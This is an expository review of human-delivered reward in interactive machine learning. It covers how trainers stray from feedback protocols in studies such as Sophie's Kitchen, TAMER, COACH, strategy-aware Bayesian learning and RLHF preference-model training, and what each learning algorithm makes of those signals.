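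Suppose a trainer rewards 90% of a dog's correct actions and punishes 10% of its wrong ones. Silence then follows 10% of the correct actions and 90% of the wrong ones, so it is nine times as likely after a mistake. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, silence is nine times as likely after a correct action. With one who responds to 90% of both, it is equally likely after either, so it gives no information about whether the dog was right. Loftin's group built an algorithm that infers which kind of trainer it has from the rewards and punishments.

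Standard Q-learning counts silence as zero, so it can reverse the first trainer's meaning when she withholds a reward to signal failure. For example, one of her rare punishments may have lowered an entry in the table to −0.3. If she then responds to the same mistake with silence, and the next state has no value yet, the entry rises to −0.21 and the program rates the mistake as less bad than before.

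A trainer's intention is harder to establish than her habit. She may stay silent after mistakes to mean "wrong", or only because she dislikes punishing. One participant described trying to reward only, and giving no reward when the dog moved away from the rat, which sounds deliberate. A learning program can interpret silence from the habit alone, as long as the habit is stable. In the first study of the rat task, however, trainers ended 22 of 144 sessions with a different strategy from the one they began with. The most common change, in ten sessions, was from rewarding only to rewarding and punishing, after which silence was largely no longer a sign of failure.

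The shares in the table depend heavily on who the trainers were. Many dog trainers learn to use rewards and avoid punishment, and in the first study people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to train the virtual dog this way. Online workers mostly gave both rewards and punishments. They had less reason to withhold feedback, since they earned a bonus if the dog learned the task. The researchers also dropped sessions in which the dog had learned less than half of the correct responses, which would have removed some sessions with very little feedback. Changing the dog into a robot made no detectable difference to the choice of strategy.

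The pattern reversed again in the house task. Its trainers had passed a check that they understood the interface, and the dog learned 90% of the tasks, yet in 81% of sessions they gave no feedback after most correct steps and most wrong steps. (A second breakdown in the same paper gives a nearly identical share, but it covers 352 sessions and the paper doesn't explain the different total.) A command took many steps, and the dog often took the right ones without any help. Peng and colleagues think this encouraged people to ignore good behaviour and save their responses for mistakes.

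"Silent after both" also misdescribes some sensible teaching. A trainer who rewards the dog only when the chair reaches the purple room is silent after nearly every correct step, and so falls into this category. Yet in Ho's simulations, every learning program mastered its task with a teacher that rewarded only reaching the goal. The researchers had not yet analysed whether the few rewards in the house task came at the goal.

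Trainers may also stay silent because they want to see what the dog can do alone. They trained 54 of the 180 tasks more than once, and in 70% of these they gave fewer signals over time. In 90% of the cases where a trainer switched from punishing mistakes to giving hardly any feedback, the dog had already learned the command. Peng and colleagues interpret this as trainers testing the dog. Bored trainers would produce much the same log, since they have less to do once the dog succeeds. The researchers considered adding a separate test phase in which the trainer can only watch, so that the program would not have to infer whether a silent trainer was still teaching.

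## Does clearer instruction, practice or a different interface bring people closer to the protocol?

Trainers who press late, fall silent or score near misses by their own rules might do better if someone explained exactly what the robot needs. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, gave people a complete teaching strategy and checked whether they used it. Their robot learned from labelled examples instead of reward. The teacher put an object in front of it and said whether the object belonged to a category. She chose what the robot would see next, which a trainer with a remote can't do, and she could take her time. This setup let the researchers grade every example, since they could calculate how much the robot learned from it.

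### Three steps to an ice cream

Twenty people taught a simulated version of the robot, called Simon. Each object consisted of two paper shapes, one above the other. Each shape had a colour, a form and a size, so an object had six properties. An "ice cream" was any circle above a yellow triangle. Simon had to learn that the circle's colour and both sizes didn't matter.

The strategy begins with one ice cream, such as a small green circle above a large yellow triangle. Each of the six properties may or may not be required, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit this example. The teacher then changes every property that doesn't matter and shows another ice cream, such as a large pink circle above a small yellow triangle. This rules out three properties and leaves 2³ = 8 rules. Finally, she shows three objects that are not ice creams, each differing from one in a single property that matters. She makes the triangle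 orange to show that its colour matters, replaces it with a square to show that the lower form matters, and replaces the circle with a square to show that the upper form matters. Each of these examples halves the number of remaining rules, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. The lesson takes five examples, the minimum for this concept.

All twenty people first taught a similar concept, a house, without advice. The experimenter then went through the strategy with ten of them and answered their questions, and a reminder stayed on the screen. The other ten were only asked to use as few examples and questions as possible.

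Seven of the ten people with the strategy managed the second step, but only one taught the concept in five examples. Most went wrong in the third step, where they changed one property at a time, as instructed, but kept changing the same one. Showing an orange triangle, a pink one and a green one demonstrates three times that colour matters, but doesn't show that form does. The wording may have encouraged this mistake, because the instructions asked for objects that differ from an ice cream "by only one property", and all three triangles do. Only the next sentence of the instructions, about changing the properties that matter one by one, rules it out.

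These people were clearly trying to follow the instructions. Examples that changed too many properties at once fell from about 21% of all examples in the lessons without advice to 3% with the strategy, but negative examples that gave Simon no new information rose from about 19% to 34%.

| | No advice (20 people) | Asked to be efficient (10) | Given the strategy (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Simon with a single rule | 8 | 2 | 3 |
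| Simon classified every object correctly at the end | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Simon's average score over the first five examples (best possible 0.82) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Average time per example or question | 10.4 s | 11.0 s | 18.1 s |

Asking for efficiency hardly changed the kind of examples people chose, and Cakmak and Thomaz think it made some people stop too early. Simon learned significantly faster with the strategy than with the request for efficiency, even though nine out of ten people didn't carry out the strategy perfectly. Simon could also classify everything correctly before it had narrowed the rules down to one, because it went by the majority of the remaining rules. The differences in the first row of the table could easily be due to chance with groups this small.

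The extra time would be a serious obstacle in live training. People with the strategy kept going back over the steps and spent far longer on each example than any of Nexi's actions lasted. A protocol for live reward has to be simple enough to follow without stopping to think, or trainers have to practise until they can follow it that way.

Practice can help. Novices in a study by Sun and colleagues practised with the ideal answer in view, and they improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they had practised teaching and by 70% on skills that were new to them. The teachers in the ice-cream study could ask Simon what it had learned, but they were not told whether their examples were good.

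Misleading feedback from the robot can even reinforce a departure from the protocol. Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, asked people to demonstrate to a robot how to lay a table. Participants were supposed to move one object at a time, showing it to the robot before demonstrating where it went. Of the four people the paper describes, one did this carefully, one combined showing and placing in a single movement, and two carried the objects to the table without clearly showing them first. The researchers chose these four to illustrate different styles, so we can't infer how common each style was. The instructions were also rather mixed, since participants were told that there was no right or wrong way of doing things. Whenever someone put an object on the table, a hidden operator made the robot say something like "I understand", so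 a person who skipped a step had reason to keep skipping it.

### A separate channel for guidance

After seeing people use reward to make requests, Thomaz and colleagues changed Sophie's Kitchen rather than trying to change the trainers. Trainers could now give guidance separately from reward by using the right mouse button to place a yellow square on an object. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action, and if the trainer had marked an object, such as the bowl, she chose at random among the actions that involved it. The left button still sent reward, but trainers could no longer attach it to an object.

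Thomaz and Breazeal describe two evaluations of guidance. In the first, Thomaz herself trained Sophie on a shortened task, ten times with guidance and ten times without. She gave one reward after every action in both conditions. Guidance reduced the average number of actions Sophie needed by 39%, from 151.5 to 92.6. In the second, ordinary players who could give both guidance and reward taught the task in 55% fewer actions than players who could give only reward, and Sophie failed 38% less often while learning.

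These results don't show whether people stopped using reward to make requests. In the original version, the evidence of such requests was that trainers rewarded empty bowls and trays on the shelf, but the new version had no object-specific rewards to count. Faster learning isn't enough evidence either. Thomaz presumably never used reward as a request, and guidance still made Sophie learn much faster because she wasted fewer actions on irrelevant objects. Ordinary players saw a larger improvement, which might be partly because they used reward less often as a request, but their task was longer, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A better test would keep the object-specific rewards, give only half the players the yellow square, and count rewards for empty bowls in both groups.

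Compliance improved in one sense, simply because the new instructions invited requests. A designer may not care whether people have become more obedient, as long as the program can now distinguish requests from judgements. But if some trainers still put requests into the reward channel out of habit, the program will treat those requests as judgements.

### A robot that responds visibly

In another version, Sophie's behaviour showed when guidance would be useful. Before acting, she looked for one second at each object involved in the actions that the program rated about equally. Visitors to a website played either this version or one with guidance but no looking. When Sophie had three or more options, players who could see her look gave 48% of their guidance, compared with 36% for the other players. When she had three or fewer, they gave 79%, compared with 85%. (Moments with exactly three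 options count in both figures.)

Players therefore directed more of their guidance to moments when the program was uncertain. However, Sophie takes longer to look at four objects than at one, so these players also had more time to click when Sophie had more options. Thomaz and Breazeal mention the extra delay as part of the design, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of seeing Sophie's options. The tests were also one-sided, and in a two-sided test the difference between 36% and 48% would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold.

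A third version gave negative reward a visible effect. If a trainer sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie reversed her last action where she could, for example by putting down the spoon she had just picked up. The program still lowered the value of the original action. Among 97 online players, this version led to significantly fewer failures than the standard one, and Sophie visited fewer different states while learning the task. She also needed somewhat fewer actions, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

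The researchers had suspected that trainers in the first study stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie didn't seem to react. If so, people should give more of them when Sophie reacts at once. The evaluation compares how well Sophie learned, so it doesn't show whether they did. Sophie may have learned better from the same negative rewards because the program now acted on a second meaning that many people had already intended.

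### More feedback, but not better play

A display can change trainers' behaviour even when the instructions and the learning program stay the same. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), people trained a TAMER program to play Tetris online, as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw only the game, another also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and a third saw a bar chart of the program's uncertainty about each placement. The researchers recruited 70 people and analysed data from the 51 who had started training and used the right login.

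| | Ordinary game (16 people) | Performance shown (16) | Uncertainty shown (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements during training, compared with the ordinary game | – | +565% | +274% |
| Feedback presses, compared with the ordinary game | – | +165% | +390% |
| Presses per placement, calculated from the two rows above | – | −60% | +31% |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

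People who saw the program's performance gave more feedback only because they trained for much longer. They responded less than half as often per placement as people with the ordinary game. People who saw the uncertainty chart trained for longer and responded more often.

The program's uncertainty calculation gave trainers an incentive to give feedback whether or not it was correct. The program measured how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. As soon as the trainer pressed a key, the current board joined that set at a distance of zero. If the three earlier boards were equally distant, a single press of either the plus or minus key would cut the displayed uncertainty by 55%.

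Li and colleagues suspect that trying to lower the bar on the chart distracted people from teaching good play. These trainers gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a pile in the middle, where the researchers thought feedback was of little use. Within this group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better programs. But the researchers didn't grade individual presses, so it is unclear whether the extra feedback was less accurate or just less useful.

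The differences in final performance were not significant either, so the study doesn't show that displaying uncertainty makes a program worse. It does show that people can give nearly five times as much feedback without a detectable improvement in performance. The instructions let trainers give as much feedback as they wanted, so pressing a key to lower the uncertainty bar broke no rule about frequency. It would still have departed from the protocol if the feedback didn't reflect the trainer's actual judgement.

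### Teaching people how to compare

The most systematic attempt to make people's judgements fit an algorithm concerns choices between two behaviours, without any live reward. Many learning programs work from such choices. They need an assumption about what makes a person choose one behaviour over another, known as a preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow the model that the program assumes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

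Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each ordinary move costs 1 point, a coin on a square adds 1, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep costs 50. The researchers taught everyone these values, so that they knew what each model would predict. They focused on two models. According to the partial return model, people prefer the path that collects more points. According to the regret model, they prefer the path that gives up less compared with the best possible play. In a world without chance events, the regret of a path is

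regret = V*(start) − [points collected + V*(end)]

where V* is the highest total that the vehicle can still earn from a given square.

If the destination is five moves away, V*(start) is 46, because the best route has four moves at −1 and a fifth that earns 50. One path goes three moves towards the destination. It scores −3 and ends on a square from which the best total is 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. Another path goes three moves the other way, over three coins, and scores 0 because each coin offsets the −1 for a move. The coins stay in place, so the vehicle can cross two of them again on its way back, and the best total from where the path ends is 45. Its regret is 46 − (0 + 45) = 1. The path with the coins is therefore better by partial return but worse by regret.

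The researchers tried four ways of bringing people's choices closer to one model or the other. The table compares each with a control group.

| What they changed | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number next to each path | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) | 39 to 43 |
| Taught people to calculate it, with practice and feedback | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) | 10 |
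| Taught it in one task and tested people in another | Closer (p < 0.01) | No detectable difference | 10 |
| Changed only the question | Slightly closer (p < 0.05) | No significant difference | 9 |

Showing participants the number worked even though nobody told them to use it. But it isn't practical, because an experimenter who could calculate the number would already know the reward the program is supposed to learn. Training doesn't have this problem, but the skill didn't always carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. People trained to use regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than those trained to use partial return. There was also less room for improvement, since people without any training already tended to choose by regret. Sun's novices may have transferred their skill more easily because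 they had learned to reproduce a single number by eye.

Changing the question took the least effort and had the weakest effect. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking about "better immediate outcomes" moved choices a little towards partial return, but asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the vehicle ended up, including good or bad luck. Instead, the question significantly shifted choices towards regret, which doesn't account for luck. Even when new wording has an effect, experimenters can't assume that people interpret it as intended.

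The p values make these results look more certain than they are, because the tests treated each choice as a separate piece of evidence. In the smaller experiments, each group had only ten people, who made about 50 choices each. The findings also apply only to people who understood the task, since the researchers excluded anyone who scored badly on a comprehension survey or preferred a path that hit a sheep. They removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60, more than half, from the one with reworded questions.

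### When obedience loses information

A trainer who follows the protocol more closely may convey less information. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, someone who judges by partial return will say that winning is better than losing, while someone who judges by regret will say that buying a ticket was a bad decision whatever the result. Both judgments are worth knowing, and a person trained to give only one leaves out the other.

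In the researchers' own training experiment, people who had learned to compare points followed the partial return model much more closely than the control group did. Yet a program that used this model to learn from their choices did worse than one that learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. Most pairs consisted of two paths with three moves each. If every move earned 1 point instead of losing 1, both totals would rise by the same amount, and a person who compares totals would still choose the same path. The program therefore can't learn from such choices whether it should reach the destination quickly or drive around collecting points forever. Pairs that include a path that ends early help to distinguish the two, but only 72 of the 500 pairs had one.

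The untrained people probably did better because they followed the model less strictly. They tended to prefer sensible decisions, so they favoured progress towards the destination even when the points alone did not. This gave the program information that the trained group had learned to leave out.

In these experiments, the researchers also supplied the goal and the points, so participants had no reason to care about anything else, such as a smoother ride. A real trainer may have wishes that the protocol doesn't mention. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they knew that a system would learn from their answers, because they wanted it to adopt a certain norm. Telling people to report only their own judgement would make their answers easier to interpret but stop them from teaching that norm. Prompting had a similar drawback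 in the virtual workshop, where ratings given on request hardly reflected how safe people felt.

A second channel therefore has an advantage over a stricter rule. If Sophie's trainers obeyed a ban on requests, the reward values would be easier to interpret, but the program would lose information about which object the trainer wanted her to use next. The yellow square lets trainers give that information separately from reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting separate sets of choices between paths, each under a different preference model, and having a program combine them. That would be harder with live reward, because a trainer would have to remember which standard applied while the robot kept moving. Even without time pressure, most of the ice-cream teachers had trouble keeping track of which property to change next.

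## What does a robot learn from reward that breaks the protocol?

Instruction, practice and a better interface reduce departures from the protocol but don't eliminate them, so the learning program still receives signals that don't mean what its designer assumed. Two invented examples show what standard Q-learning does with a request and with generous praise. Both are set in Sophie's Kitchen and use its step size of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.75.

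### A request for the bowl

Sophie is facing the oven with empty hands. All five objects are on the shelf, and every value she has stored is zero. She turns to the shelf. The trainer wants her to pick up the bowl next and sends +1, but the program credits the reward to the turn Sophie has just made:

Q(facing the oven, turn to the shelf) = 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. At the shelf, Sophie can pick up any of five objects or turn in either direction. All seven actions have a value of 0, so she chooses at random. Her chance of picking up the bowl is one in seven, the same as before the request.

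Suppose Sophie turns back to the oven instead. She earns no reward, but she reaches a state in which one action has a value of 0.3. The value of turning back therefore rises to 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675, which is higher than the value of picking up the bowl. If she turns to the shelf again and the trainer repeats the request, the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.53. The next time she turns away, the value of turning away rises to 0.17. Repeated requests for the bowl thus make Sophie more likely to turn away from it and come back.

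The trainer can stop this by punishing the turn away from the shelf. Sophie may also pick up the bowl by chance and earn praise for it, because she chooses at random among the actions whose values are close to the highest. Turning to the shelf is a sensible step for a robot that needs a bowl, so the misplaced credit isn't entirely wrong. Misplaced credit does more harm when the request follows a mistake. If Sophie has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf and the trainer clicks to mean "pick it up again", the program rewards her for putting it down.

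Such requests seem to slow learning rather than prevent it. Most people in the original kitchen study sent rewards that looked like requests, but Thomaz and colleagues report only one failure to teach Sophie the task.

### A loop worth more than a cake

In the same study, 69.8% of an average participant's rewards were positive. If every reward had been either +1 or −1, the average would have been about +0.4. Suppose a trainer's rewards average +0.4 per step for as long as Sophie keeps moving. An endless loop is then worth

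0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.75² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.75) = 1.6

If Sophie can finish the cake immediately for a reward of +1, after which the round ends, finishing is worth only 1.

A trainer who punishes some actions can also create such a loop. Sophie stands in front of the oven with the tray of batter. The trainer sends −0.2 whenever she turns away and, out of relief, +1 whenever she turns back. These rewards also average 0.4. The loop is worth about 1.26 when it starts with the punished turn, so Sophie learns to turn away from the oven even though one more action would finish the cake.

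The loop's advantage is greatest right before the goal, at 0.6. Four steps earlier, the direct route also collects 0.4 per step on the way, and the advantage is only about 0.19. With a discount factor of 0.75, a loop beats a final reward of +1 if its reward averages more than 0.25 per step, while with a factor of 0.99 an average above 0.01 is enough.

The real kitchen was probably close to the break-even point. Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action, which lowers the average from 0.4 to about 0.3 per step and the value of the loop to about 1.2. The kitchen's built-in penalty of 0.04 per step lowers that value to just under 1.1. Sophie also received an automatic reward for a finished cake, which could easily have made finishing worth more than the loop. Real trainers also don't praise at a steady rate, and a trainer who punishes backward steps firmly enough removes the loop.

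Some of Ho's virtual dogs fell into similar loops, wandering along the path to earn praise. Still, MacGlashan and colleagues mention two applications, a prosthetic arm and a chat program, where treating feedback as reward had some success.

### Acting on the trainer's judgement

One way to prevent loops is to stop adding up future reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based TAMER on the idea that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences of an action. A trainer who sees Sophie turn away from the oven disapproves at once, knowing that this delays the cake. If the trainer's feedback already reflects those consequences, the program doesn't need to calculate them.

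At each step, TAMER adds up the presses since the previous step. If the total isn't zero, it moves its predicted reward for the action towards that total. Because the robot takes the action with the highest prediction, this amounts to Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. In front of the oven, Sophie trained this way would put the tray in (+1) rather than turn away (−0.2), and finish the cake.

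The disadvantage, as Knox and colleagues point out, is that the trainer has to teach what is right in each situation. A reward for the finished cake doesn't spread back to earlier steps as it would with Q-learning.

TAMER doesn't update its predictions when the trainer is silent, because she may be distracted or may be satisfied with the result and have stopped training. This suits how people behaved in Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, where most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth of ten games because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

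The program can also allow for reaction time by dividing a reward among several recent actions. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top, and it chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press refers to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

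Dividing the credit helps with late presses but makes early ones worse, because the program then credits actions even further back. Knox and Stone tried to prevent early presses by telling Tetris trainers not to give feedback on a move until it was complete, and by warning Mountain Car trainers not to reinforce an action they anticipated but that had not yet occurred. This rule is much clearer than the one in Sophie's Kitchen, but the paper doesn't report any check of whether people followed it. Knox later observed informally that people sometimes reward actions in advance, so some trainers may not have followed it.

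TAMER also handles a changing standard poorly. Knox and Stone expected trainers to demand more as the program improved, though they hadn't tested this, so they chose a method that keeps adjusting its predictions. That method still mixes old and new standards. The Tetris instructions even encouraged trainers to change their standard, suggesting that they punish more often and praise less often until the desired move appeared, then reward it heavily.

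MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on their TurtleBot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder, giving many rapid rewards for staying. When they then showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded this once, it moved forward. To see why, suppose the program predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. A single +1 is lower than the predicted 5, so it acts as a punishment. If the update moves the prediction halfway to 1, the prediction for staying falls to 3, and the robot moves forward because that action now has the higher predicted reward.

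TAMER can limit the effect of occasional wrong presses. On Nexi, the wheeled robot, the program predicted the reward for an action by averaging the rewards from similar past situations, and it used more of them as training went on. With 100 stored examples of an action, it averaged over ten, so one mistaken press could account for at most a tenth of the average. Averaging doesn't help against habitual mistakes, which would affect many of the ten examples in the same way.

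Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had programs that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable program that learned from the game's own score was clearing about 5 lines by then and needed around 120 games to reach 50. Other methods, though, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the five worst trainers' programs did somewhat worse than a well-tuned program that learned without a human.

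These results show that ordinary people can train a TAMER program quickly, at least after practice and some coaching. They don't show how much of the success comes from the way TAMER interprets feedback, because the other programs in Knox and Stone's comparison learned from a score that a programmer had defined. To find that out, Knox and Stone would have had to give the same trainers a Q-learning program that learned from their presses.

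### Feedback as a comparison

COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan's group, is designed for trainers who judge an action against what the robot usually does. It doesn't predict rewards. Instead, it directly changes how likely the robot is to repeat the action the feedback refers to:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, α is the step size and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger correction, which compensates for the robot trying them less often.

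Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and learns with a step size of 0.3. In the simplest version of the algorithm, with one adjustable number per action, a reward of +1 raises the probability of the action it just took to about 57%, and a reward of +0.2 raises it to about 51.5%. Even small praise makes the action more likely, so a trainer can reduce her rewards because she is tired, or because the robot has mastered the task, without undoing what it has learned.

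A trainer can also praise an action early on and punish it later. Suppose three actions have long-term values of 1, 2 and 3, and the robot almost always takes the worst one. If it tries the middle action, that is 1 better than usual, so the trainer praises it. Once the robot almost always takes the best action, the middle one is 1 worse than usual, so the trainer punishes it. TAMER would combine the praise and the punishment into one prediction between the two. With COACH, the praise first moves the robot towards the middle action, and the punishment later moves it away.

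MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if feedback equals an action's advantage over the robot's current policy, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. Trainers have to estimate the policy by watching the robot. The experiment with the scripted dog suggests that their feedback matches the advantage only roughly.

Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a given state breaks the protocol but doesn't bias learning, because the effects cancel out on average. If a trainer is 0.4 too generous about everything Sophie does in front of the oven, learning becomes noisier but doesn't systematically favour a loop. However, on the TurtleBot the researchers used a variant that directly changes the robot's preferences between actions, and with that variant the effects don't generally cancel out.

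The robot version also depends heavily on the trainer knowing what each button does. Besides +1 and −1, the controller had a +4 button. The program divided the credit for each press among earlier decisions, with less for older ones. For +1 and −1, the credit halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it faded so slowly that a decision from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the full amount. The trainer learned to use +4 to reward a whole sequence of behaviour. A novice would probably assume it meant "four times as good" and might press it after one good turn. That would also strengthen whatever the robot had been doing for the last few minutes.

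That trainer, one of the researchers, taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, and deliberately varied the size of the rewards and let them shrink. In one lesson, the robot first learned to follow a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a reward of +4, after which the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts.

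So COACH did better with a trainer who understood it and taught in the way it was designed for. The evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour came from ordinary people giving feedback to a scripted dog. The paper does not test whether such people's feedback would successfully train a COACH robot.

### Working out what silence means

Both TAMER and COACH ignore silence, although some trainers use it deliberately. Loftin's group assumes that the meaning of feedback depends on both the trainer's strategy and the behaviour she wants. Their method, strategy-aware Bayesian learning, estimates how probable the trainer's response would be if the action had been correct and if it had been wrong.

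Peng and colleagues describe the underlying model. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then either responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ₊ if she thinks the action was correct and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. After an action that really was correct, the probability of silence is therefore

(1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

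The trainer from the earlier example, who rewards 90% of correct actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones, may also misjudge some actions. If she misjudges 10% of them (ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), the model gives these probabilities:

| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 81% | 9% |
| Punishment | 1% | 9% |
| Silence | 18% | 82% |

If an action is initially equally likely to be correct or wrong, one silence raises the probability that it was wrong to 82%, and a second silence raises it to about 95%. A reward raises the probability that the action was correct to 90%, so silence from this trainer is almost as informative as a reward. The program ignores the size of a reward and doesn't maximize total reward, so it has no reason to repeat a cycle of actions to collect more.

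The program may not know the trainer's strategy in advance. A second version considers every strategy on a list and looks for the behaviour that best explains the feedback across them. If earlier rewards and punishments have made the right action clear in some situations, the program can see what the trainer does after correct and wrong actions there, and use this to interpret her silence elsewhere.

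For longer tasks, the researchers had the program learn which goal the trainer has in mind. It receives a list of possible goals, such as taking the blue chair to the purple room, and works out the best way to achieve each one. An action counts as correct if it is a good step towards the trainer's goal, so each press is evidence about that goal. This lets the dog act sensibly even in rooms where it has never received feedback, but it can't learn a goal that isn't on the list.

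The method assumes that the trainer's strategy stays the same throughout a session, but 26 of the 30 people in Peng's house experiment changed theirs at least once during the tasks. Suppose the trainer from the table has rewarded an action five times and then stops responding because the dog has learned it. A program that still uses the old probabilities treats every silence as a sign that the action was probably wrong. After eight silences in a row, it would rate the action more likely wrong than right. The version that estimates the strategy might detect the change, but it also fits a single strategy to the whole session.

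According to Peng and colleagues, programs that took the trainer's strategy into account could outperform programs that ignored it, and college students, dog trainers and online workers all trained the dog successfully in the simple task with the rat. The evidence for longer tasks is weaker. Online workers taught the dog most of the commands in the house with little feedback, but the study didn't compare the dog's program with one that ignored silence. The program may have succeeded because it had a short list of goals to choose from. The tutorial also told people that a punishment could mean the dog should consider a different task, which matches how the program works.

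None of the three methods treats the reward as a request for the bowl. TAMER credits it to Sophie's turn towards the shelf, but this doesn't raise the value of turning away from the shelf, because TAMER doesn't count later reward when it values an action. COACH makes the turn towards the shelf more likely. Strategy-aware learning counts the reward as nine-to-one evidence that the turn was correct, and repeating the reward strengthens that evidence. The version with a list of goals comes closest. There, a reward for turning to the shelf makes every goal that requires something from the shelf more likely, but it favours goals that require the flour as much as those that require the bowl.

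### Signals without a fixed meaning

If trainers add their own speech and touch, a program could try to learn what those signals mean. Austermann and Yamada tried this on recordings of ten people who had used whatever words they liked to teach AIBO, a robot dog, to play games. Their system had to tell approval from disapproval without a dictionary or a transcript.

The program first groups utterances that are likely to contain the same words and, separately, those with similar pitch and loudness. It sorts touches into three groups by duration. It then links each group to approval or disapproval using a model of classical conditioning, the process by which a dog learns that a bell means food. Whatever the trainer says or does right after AIBO makes a move becomes more strongly linked to approval if the move was good and to disapproval if it was bad.

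Each link grows by a fraction of the gap between a maximum of 1 and the combined strength of all the signals present. Suppose the fraction is 0.3. If a new phrase is the only signal that accompanies a good move, its strength rises from 0 to 0.3 the first time and to 0.51 the second. But if the trainer also pats AIBO's head, and the pat already has a strength of 0.9, the phrase rises by only 0.03. The program therefore concentrates on a person's most reliable signal. This could be a drawback when trainers sometimes replace a touch with speech, as those in Austermann's pilot study did, because the program would have learned less about the speech. An additional step partly compensates by giving a new signal some of the meaning of a familiar one that occurs with it.

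The system classified 95.97% of the feedback correctly, compared with 83.53% from speech content alone, 84.27% from tone of voice alone and 88.17% from touch alone, so people's habit of using several channels at once helped. The two researchers also published a lower figure, 90.33%, for their system with the same kind of games. Both figures are well above the roughly 55% that always guessing "approval" would have scored on the data behind the higher one.

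Errors at this rate need not do much damage. If a program turns approval into +1 and disapproval into −1, and makes random mistakes 4% of the time, an action that always earns approval receives an average reward of +0.92. At 90.33% accuracy, the average is still about +0.81. The robot would learn more slowly but still prefer the right actions. A systematic error, such as always mistaking an excited warning for praise, would be more serious, and it may not show up in the average accuracy.

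All of this assumes that the robot already knows which moves are good. AIBO had the rules of the games, so the program could label each remark without understanding it. A robot with that knowledge doesn't need a person to teach it the game, so the purpose is to learn how someone gives feedback in a game and then use that for a task the robot doesn't know. Austermann and Yamada leave open whether feedback learned in a game will work for a real task. They trained the system separately for each person and evaluated it on recordings after the sessions, but did not use it to teach AIBO anything new.

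The assumption also fails when the trainer and the program disagree. In Connect Four, a hesitant "Is this good?" would count as approval after a good move and as disapproval after a bad one. A request for the next move would also count as approval if it followed a good move. Q-learning makes the same mistake with the bowl.

Facial expressions raise a similar problem, since a program can't learn what people's faces mean without information about what they are reacting to. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a system that learned to translate facial reactions into a few levels of reward. The researchers used it to train a program during a session and to evaluate behaviour in a different task. They acknowledge that the people they recorded were watching closely, whereas people near a working robot often have their own tasks. They also acknowledge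 that the system doesn't account for changes in what people expect. If an observer smiles at a robot's first success but not at its twentieth, the program could register a decline in the robot's performance.

Language could solve the problem with requests because a sentence can name the action it is about. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes RATLE, Maclin and Shavlik's system, which turns a person's suggestions into changes to the values that Q-learning uses. "Pick up the bowl" could then raise the value of picking up the bowl rather than the value of turning to the shelf. The survey describes these suggestions as natural language, but Knox and Stone list Maclin and Shavlik's work among systems that require people to give advice in a scripting or programming language. That requirement would exclude most of the people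 that human-delivered reward is meant for.

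## What can an experiment with human-delivered reward show if compliance was not checked?

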